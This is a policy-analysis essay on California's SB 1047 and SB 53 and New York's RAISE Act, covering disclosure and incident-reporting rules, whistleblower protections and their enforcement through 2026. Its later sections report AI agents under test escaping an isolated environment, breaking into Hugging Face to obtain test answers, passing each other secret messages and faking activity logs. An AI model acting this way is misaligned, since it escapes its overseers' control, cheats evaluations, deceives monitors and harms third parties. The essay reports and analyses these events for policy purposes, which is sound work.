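These three examples involve much stronger rules than the group recommended for AI. They show that industries can prosper under substantive rules. But regulators already knew how to test a chemical, a staircase or a belt, so the examples have the same weakness as the comparison with aircraft and medicines that Bengio and Hinton made in 2024.

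Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair, because AI companies had voluntarily published safety reports and frameworks. The group replied that it did not mean to suggest the companies had the same motives. Its recommendations do not depend on bad motives, because an honest company also has commercial reasons to publish selectively.

### Rules that produce evidence

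The group called its approach "trust but verify". It said lawmakers should use developers' expertise, since nobody else knows their models as well, but give others the means to check developers' claims. The group recommended greater transparency, third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents.

**Transparency.** Developers would publish information about the risks they have identified, their mitigations, their security, their pre-release tests and how people use their models. Most of this information stays inside the companies. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for the effects of their models in use. Companies can improve without a law. The average overall score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, as the Center for Democracy &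 Technology (2025), an advocacy group, noted in its comments on the draft.

A company can publish its safety practices even if its tests are poor, so a duty to publish them need not wait for better science. Once several companies have done so, lawmakers can see which practices are common and which are missing, and may be able to write minimum standards. Courts can use the same information to decide what reasonable care requires.

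Companies may object that disclosure exposes trade secrets or security weaknesses. The group argued that industry norms were so undeveloped that companies could reveal much more with little risk, for example by publishing information their competitors already have. It also warned that the First Amendment limits what a state can compel a company to say. Courts are more likely to uphold a requirement to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than one that calls for subjective judgments. Immature science could therefore expose even a disclosure law to legal challenge, because a company's list of the tests it ran is factual but its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is highly subjective.

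Outside researchers may find problems that developers have missed and so cannot disclose. They are more numerous and more varied than any company's staff, and they have less reason to play down a problem. But companies' terms of service often forbid the testing this requires, such as trying to break a model's safeguards. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbor, which would protect good-faith researchers from bans and lawsuits.

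The working group supported such protection and a system for sharing findings, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Repeated testing by outsiders could show which evaluations are reliable. A later law could require those evaluations, or cover models based on their measured risk instead of the computing power used to train them. The group thought risk-based thresholds were promising but was unsure which tests were good enough.

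Several commenters objected that third-party assessment was itself immature, with few standards and poor access to models. This is a strong argument against requiring an auditor's approval before release, but a much weaker one against a safe harbor, which only allows people to look for problems.

An employee may know that a company skipped a test or released a model against its own safety policy, while outsiders may have no way to find out. Most existing whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, but breaking a company's own policy may be legal, so the group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports. It also discussed covering contractors, which would improve accountability but impose more costs on companies.

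An employee can report a broken promise without settling any scientific dispute. If such reports showed that companies often ignored their safety plans, lawmakers would have good reason to make the plans enforceable. Employees can also expose false statements in what a company publishes, which makes the transparency rules more useful.

After release, evidence about harm comes from millions of separate uses. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explains that private companies hold most of the information about how systems perform in use. The working group recommended requiring developers to report certain events to the government and letting users report them voluntarily. Agencies could then look for patterns, act under their existing powers, and identify harms that need new rules.

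The group said one advantage of incident reporting is that regulators can discover harms they did not foresee. Yet it advised starting with a narrow list of tightly defined harms, which will probably exclude the unforeseen ones. Voluntary reports and regular revisions of the list could reduce this problem but would not remove it.

The group also suggested that developers that did enough testing before release might be exempt from mandatory reporting. This is hard to reconcile with its low opinion of current tests. If tests are unreliable, passing them is a weak reason for an exemption, and reports from actual use are especially valuable.

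Researchers have continued to ask for this kind of rule. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues wrote that policymakers could greatly help research by setting up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

### Whether the evidence would be good enough, and whether anyone would act

Requiring companies to publish test results does not necessarily make the results comparable. One developer might report that its model gave novices no significant help after testing 20 students for an hour, and another might report the same after testing 200 people for a month. A reader who saw only the conclusions would think the models equally safe. Publishing the methods too would show how the tests differed, but not how the first model would have done in the longer test.

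Disclosures may also be misleading or false. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and nothing improves. They propose making information public, so that journalists and researchers can examine it, and protecting the people who can expose false claims. These measures should catch some false disclosures, but they cannot make a weak test more informative.

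Incident reports usually arrive after something has gone wrong. This is acceptable for small, frequent harms, because a regulator can learn from early cases how to prevent later ones. It is much less acceptable for a disease outbreak that kills thousands of people. Reports of near misses can give earlier warning, but only if companies notice the near misses and admit to them. The group cited research on adverse drug events that found poor compliance even where reporting was mandatory.

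Critics of evidence-based policy also worried that gathering evidence could become a substitute for acting on it. A simple calculation shows how valuable evidence can be if the legislature does act on it. Suppose a safety mandate would cost $1 billion a year, and there is a 5% chance that, without it, AI will cause $10 billion of damage a year. The mandate would prevent an expected $500 million of damage a year, half of what it costs. Now suppose that a reporting rule costing $10 million a year would reveal whether the danger was real, and that the legislature would impose the mandate if it was. The rule would have a 5% chance of leading to a net saving of $9 billion a year, worth $450 million on average. That is far more than the rule costs, even though imposing the mandate without the evidence would cost more than it saved on average.

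But if the reports have only a one-in-ten chance of revealing a real danger, and the legislature then has a one-in-ten chance of acting, the expected benefit falls to $4.5 million a year, less than half the cost of the reports. The rule also doesn't prevent harm while the state is learning. If the danger is a single irreversible disaster, the proof may come too late for the state to use it.

Some companies may fear that disclosure will lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that new rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers they were needed, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is a fair answer, but it means supporters cannot promise companies that a disclosure law won't lead to stricter rules.

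California still legislated after the call for better evidence. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes Wiener's next bill as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. When Newsom signed it that September, the group's leaders said it moved the state toward "trust but verify" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Their report had recommended a concrete plan for basing future decisions on what companies disclosed, but did not specify which findings should lead to stricter rules.

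## July to December 2025: SB 53 replaces safety duties with disclosure

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it lets them decide how safe their models must be. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents, contains no duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model.

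SB 53 began as a smaller measure on whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for startups and researchers. In July, three weeks after the California Report came out, Wiener added disclosure and incident reporting. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents these additions as an application of the report's "trust, but verify" approach.

### What changed from SB 1047

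SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table compares SB 53 with the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
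|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Release of models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No restriction |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down before training starts | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
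| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees only, with special protection for those who work on risk |

Both bills required a developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Under SB 1047, the plan had to be good enough to fulfill the duty of reasonable care. SB 53 lists ten subjects that the plan must cover and sets no minimum standard for any of them. The law mentions care only in its opening findings, where the legislature writes that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Developers still owe the ordinary duty of care under negligence law, because SB 53 leaves other legal obligations in place. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused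 by AI, according to Senator Scott Wiener's September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

SB 53 is tougher than its predecessor in one respect. The attorney general can seek a fine before anyone is hurt if a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The state can enforce a company's promises regardless of how much safety they provide.

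The result looks much like half of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal. It leaves out the other half, in which, after a catastrophe, courts would have considered the quality of the developer's plan.

The maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

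### What a developer has to know

To write a framework, a company needs to know its own procedures. It must explain, among other things, how it decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it chooses mitigations, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It can meet this disclosure duty even if its tests are poor.

A company may need more science to follow its SB 53 framework, depending on what it has promised. An investigator can check its records if it promised to run three named tests before each release, but a promise to keep the risk of weapons misuse "acceptably low" creates the same measurement problem as SB 1047. A company worried about fines therefore has a reason to promise only procedures, or to be vague. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

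The transparency report for each new model is undemanding. All frontier developers must publish facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The assessments must follow the company's framework, but they don't have to be good enough to show whether the model is safe.

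Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. One such risk, that a model might get around the company's oversight, is hard to measure, but a company can meet the duty by summarizing an inconclusive assessment.

Incident reporting requires more science than the other disclosure duties. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

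- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

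SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

As an example of deception, Senator Scott Wiener's release describes a developer that catches a model lying, during routine testing, about how well its safety controls work. The developer would then have to judge whether the lie had materially increased the chance of a catastrophe, and in 2025 there was no settled method for doing so. The 15-day reporting deadline is less of a problem, because a developer that learns more later can amend its report.

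The ban on false statements also depends on the state of the science, in a way that favors developers. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception does not cover a company that invents a test result, but it is harder to judge whether it covers one that calls its model safe after a weak test. The less anyone knows about measuring the danger, the more claims a court may accept as reasonable.

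Supporters hoped these duties would inform later laws. Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the AI company Elicit, predicted in the same release that SB 53 would help provide "all the evidence we need to make informed policy decisions". This is too hopeful, because the law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public records act, so outside researchers will see little of the most revealing material. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an anonymized annual report on incidents, and the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the law should cover different models or developers. Neither agency has to recommend whether the duties should become stricter.

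### An audit postponed, then dropped

In July, the legislature briefly used the immaturity argument to justify delaying an audit requirement. At a hearing on July 16, Wiener agreed to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the delay by citing the public comments on the California Report that had called third-party assessment immature.

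The committee did not accept this as a reason to have no audits. It argued that government should help create markets that serve the public when economic forces fail to create them, and that nobody lets students grade their own exams. On this view, a legal deadline would help the auditing industry mature, because firms could hire and train people knowing they would have customers.

These audits would have been much easier than the ones in SB 1047, which covered the duty of reasonable care. Under the July text of SB 53, auditors would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety plan, and whether any part of the plan was too unclear to determine compliance. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether the tests were good. Checking the plan for clarity would also have discouraged vague promises, which the final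 law does little to prevent.

The September 5 amendments removed the audits. In its analysis for a September 11 hearing, the committee listed this first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". It did not suggest that auditors would still be unready in 2030. The industry letters it quoted do not discuss the audit clause, so they do not show who wanted it removed. The weakness of AI auditing in 2025 was a good reason to postpone the audits but a poor reason to cancel them, since they were more than four years away and the legislature could have postponed them again.

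### What else the legislature cut

The July text required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a frontier model onto a server abroad, the developer would not have to report it until someone was killed or injured, and it might never learn that the stolen model was involved.

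The legislature narrowed other parts of the definition too. It removed loss-of-control incidents that damage only property. The July text had also covered any deceptive attempt by a model to subvert the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke one. The legislature added a requirement that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The immaturity of safety science does not explain these changes. A company can recognize a break-in without any theory of AI risk, but it may need a long investigation to connect it to a later injury. The legislature made the reporting duty depend more on difficult judgments by limiting it to thefts that cause harm and deception that is demonstrably dangerous. The California Report's advice to start with a narrow list of incidents offers some support for the cuts, but thefts of frontier models are probably too rare for reports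 of them to overwhelm the state.

The argument better explains another deletion. The July version of the bill would have required a developer to tell the state when a model first crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. Whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on uncertain tests, and a company could have avoided reporting by setting its thresholds high. Even so, these reports would have warned the state before any harm occurred, which reports under the final definition seldom do.

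The final law also requires less detail in transparency reports. The July version required developers to explain why their evidence supported their conclusions and to describe any limitations in their assessments. The final law requires only summaries of the assessments and their results, so reports can leave out the details readers need most when the tests are weak.

The final law lowered the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, but it also removed protections for companies that make minor mistakes. In the committee's July amendments, the $10 million limit applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. An unknowing violation that created no such risk carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a first offender could avoid the fine by correcting the problem within 30 days. The final law has a single limit of $1 million, with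 the amount depending on severity, and no period for corrections.

The July version had also protected contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk and reported a danger. The September amendments removed protection for these groups.

### What science explains and what lobbying explains

The argument that the science is immature was a large part of the reason SB 53 replaced a duty of care with disclosure. Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence, and his experts had recommended rules that would produce that evidence. The cuts to the bill between July and September had more to do with lobbying.

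In a July letter quoted by the committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked the legislature to:

- accept existing model cards (the documents that companies publish about their models) with only a high-level summary of evaluations
- keep contractors out of the definition of an employee
- stop punishing unintentional false statements
- exclude risks from publicly available information
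- limit the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered.

The final law did all of this in some form. The committee attributed the narrowing of the bill to opposition, though the letter may not have caused every change. The legislature did not grant the trade groups' requests for 60 days to correct violations or for a law based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size.

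Some of the opponents' arguments did rely on the science being immature, but this time they were aimed at disclosure. The trade groups warned that a detailed public plan could tie a developer to one mitigation after a better one had appeared. This objection is weak because the developer could revise the plan if it published its reasons. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the definition of catastrophic risk lacked "clear and objective thresholds". That is a fair criticism of duties that require someone to decide whether a risk is material, but it does not show that a company would struggle to describe its own tests.

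Other objections were unrelated to the science. The trade groups compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting a map of its security cameras. The bill already allowed companies to redact such information, though they had to describe the kind of material they removed and explain why.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the critics of SB 1047

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, preferring its disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year (Anthropic, 2025). That phrase describes SB 1047's shutdown requirement better than its duty of care, which let developers choose their own tests. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalize what Anthropic and several competitors already did, and would stop competition from pushing them to disclose less.

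Anthropic also wanted the bill to go further, by requiring developers to give more detail about their tests and mitigations and by letting regulators update the rules. So although Anthropic had called safety practices too unsettled for detailed regulation in 2024, in 2025 it believed developers could disclose more than California was about to require.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on August 11 without naming SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He argued that inconsistent state rules would duplicate existing commitments and help Chinese competitors.

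Lehane did not claim that the science was too immature. He assumed that useful testing was possible, writing in the letter that national bodies could carry out safety reviews that a state "simply cannot do", including tests that require sensitive information. That is a good reason for a state to rely on federal testers, but it does little to justify counting a signature as compliance, because a company can sign a code and then break it.

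The legislature adopted a small part of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules or guidance on incident reporting that are at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then comply with the state's reporting requirement by following them. If it fails to follow them, it violates California law. The provision does not cover the European code or any of SB 53's other duties.

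Several opponents of SB 1047 became less hostile. The California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA, joined by the trade group TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, and in September they thanked Wiener for improving the bill. They still objected that a small company could build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The California Report had also cautioned against relying on company size. This is a reasonable criticism of the revenue threshold, but it supports covering more developers.

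Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047, had since helped lead the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 drew on. The committee also listed the University of California among the bill's supporters. The university's official position does not show that the researchers at its campuses who had opposed SB 1047 changed their minds.

Some people supported both bills. Stuart Russell, who had called SB 1047 the bare minimum in 2024, praised SB 53 and said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

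### The whistleblower rules

The whistleblower rules help enforce the rest of the law, because an employee may know that a published framework is misleading. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, the rules' main strength is the range of problems that employees can now report. California already protected employees who reported violations of the law. SB 53 makes it illegal to break a published framework, hide a critical safety incident or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so any employee who reports one of these to the authorities now has that protection.

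SB 53 gives additional protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. LawAI considers this standard favorable to whistleblowers.

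Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports and responses each quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

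Critics think that the rules protect too few people. It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI notes that the term might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The rules do not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models or run safety evaluations. A contractor who finds that a safeguard fails may therefore have little protection if they report that the company released the model anyway.

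The rules also exclude many serious risks. A danger to 40 people would not qualify as a catastrophic risk, nor would one that might kill hundreds in separate incidents. A cyberattack directed by a human does not count either, however large. The July definition had included helping with a cyberattack, but the trade groups objected that existing software could already do that.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Princeton researcher Luskin (2025) argues that these conditions may discourage people from coming forward and will lead to long, expensive lawsuits. Luskin also objects that employees should not have to wait for deaths or injuries before reporting concerns. This second objection misreads the law, which uses the list of incidents to define who is covered. A covered employee can warn of a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. But Luskin's criticism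 of the threshold is sound, and LawAI also calls catastrophic risk a difficult bar to calculate.

That difficulty fits poorly with the reasoning behind the rest of the law. The legislature did not require companies to show that the risk of a catastrophe was acceptably low, partly because of doubts that anyone could measure it. Yet an employee who wants protection for reporting a lawful but dangerous activity must consider whether it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The employee does not need a precise estimate, because reasonable cause is a much lower standard than reasonable assurance, but a cautious person may still decide that it is safer to say nothing.

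Retaliation may also cost the company little. LawAI puts the state's fine at no more than $10,000 per violation, though an employee can sue as well. It adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law. Luskin points to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, as an example of stronger protections. It would cover contractors and protect good-faith reports of possible security vulnerabilities, without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

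### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to keeping a substantive duty. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which required developers to write a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers faced fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the act's transparency requirements and up to $30 million for later ones.

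The bill also prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California had dropped a very similar ban when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. The objection that nobody could reliably measure such a risk applied fully to New York's version.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 with the ban still in it, after reaching an agreement with legislators to amend it the following year. The amendments dropped the ban and replaced much of the bill's text with provisions modeled on SB 53. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

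Hochul's public explanation was that the law built on California's framework and gave the country's leading technology states a common benchmark while the federal government failed to act. Better safety tests would not address this concern, which is closer to Lehane's argument for harmonized rules than to Lofgren's argument about immature science.

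## January to September 2026: the disclosure law in use

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and events soon tested the idea that a disclosure law suits an immature science. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its published plan. Over the summer, several companies' models entered the computer systems of outside organizations during tests.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

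On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to capability levels. A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the release might have been illegal, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they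 publish.

The dispute was about where one phrase appears in a table. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the entry for High cybersecurity capability has separate columns for the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards it requires. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", without further conditions. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear only in the risk column, where OpenAI explains how a model that could bypass monitoring might undermine the company's control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

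OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

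The Midas Project had the better argument on the text. The framework lists the safeguards required at this level without mentioning autonomy beside them. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's reading has some support, because the danger the framework cites to justify these safeguards arises only with autonomy, and a later table lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a response to long-range autonomy. But that entry doesn't settle the matter, because read literally it requires the report whenever a model has High capability in any category.

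OpenAI could have avoided the argument by revising its framework before the release, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

### A promise that depended on an ability nobody could measure

If OpenAI's reading was right, anyone enforcing the law would have had to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated the ability on these proxies and that internal experts had confirmed this.

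The evidence OpenAI published was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage operations by the security company Irregular. Since OpenAI had not set a score at which a model would count as autonomous, an investigator could not have used these results to settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex did.

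OpenAI also treated two doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex in opposite ways. It was not certain that the model had High cyber capability, but applied safeguards against misuse because it could not rule this out. It also could not reliably measure the model's autonomy, but took this lack of evidence as a reason not to require the misalignment safeguards. It monitored internal use of the model, but acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a formal safeguards report would have required.

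The measurement problem that critics raised against SB 1047 can therefore affect even a promise to add a specific safeguard, if the promise applies only to models with an ability that nobody can measure. A developer could avoid this by promising to apply the safeguard unless it has shown that the model lacks the ability. Weak tests would then lead to more protection, but SB 53 does not require companies to write their promises that way.

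Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, that no independent body could settle the Codex dispute before the model's release. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* that without third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in "fairly egregious cases". The Codex dispute was not egregious, but the office's refusal to comment does not show that it did nothing.

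### Clear promises and vague ones

A company's commitment is easier to check when it includes a number. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to coding models, but outsiders could see that the score exceeded it.

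Some companies have used separate documents for their legal duties and their more ambitious commitments. By May 2026, OpenAI had designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. This document is vaguer than the Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. The company uses "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. If this document already bound OpenAI in February, the Midas Project based its complaint on the wrong text.

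Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that set risk levels but attached no binding mitigations to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But weaker tests make it harder for an outsider to contradict such a declaration.

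The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing standards, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker defense of SB 53, because a company can reduce its legal risk under the law by promising less.

### Models under test enter outside systems

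On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The company had been testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and placed the agents in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

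The agents took more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The research nonprofit METR later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

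KQED reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had left its test environment and posted material on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI also wrote in July that its existing evaluations had failed to capture unwanted behavior by an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Anthropic said the same month that its Claude models had entered three outside organizations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access.

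KQED warned in July that silence from other developers, including Meta, did not mean they had nothing to report, and Meta's later disclosure confirmed this. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

The Hugging Face attack also revived the February dispute. OpenAI's agents had reportedly worked for days without human direction, the ability OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. In an interview for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The models in the attack were newer, so their behavior does not show that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex.

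Several safety advocates went further and told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI had pledged to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can qualify by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many critical systems. Johnston thought the models qualified on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.

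In August, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused some internal work on the model. It also suspended its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was willing to apply its strictest category, but the state might not have been able to compel the pause. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI repeats its definition of Critical cyber capability almost word for word, but replaces the pledge to halt with a judgment about whether the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels".

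### The words that left the intrusion unreported

Three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth category, for deceptive models, might have applied. Arnold and Llerena of LawAI tested the incident against each part of that category's definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They first published the analysis in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security.

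The first condition is that a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents had arguably met it, because they had bypassed restrictions to cheat on a test, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. METR's later finding about the faked logs makes the case for deception much stronger.

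The behavior must also have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. Their reading fits the words better, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The intrusion caused limited financial harm, which Arnold and Llerena considered far short of the mass injuries or billion-dollar damage that the law treats as a catastrophe.

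There is a reasonable argument on the other side. The law covers the risk that a model will carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, and the agents had just attacked a real company without instructions. If the agents had also reached OpenAI's Critical level, OpenAI could hardly have denied that the risk of catastrophe had increased, since it reserves that level for new ways of causing severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But experts could argue about this for months, and a company has 15 days to decide whether to report.

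The faked logs would probably have been enough under the July 2025 text of the bill, which lacked the condition about catastrophic risk. OpenAI did not have to assess that risk to recognize that its agents had entered another company's servers, but it needed monitoring good enough to detect the intrusion, which Hugging Face noticed first.

### The August hearing and the limited investigation

State officials agreed that the law did not apply. On August 10, the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it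 was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

METR published its finding about the faked logs in late August, so Snow did not have it at the hearing. The finding might have changed the answer on deception, but not necessarily the answer on catastrophic risk.

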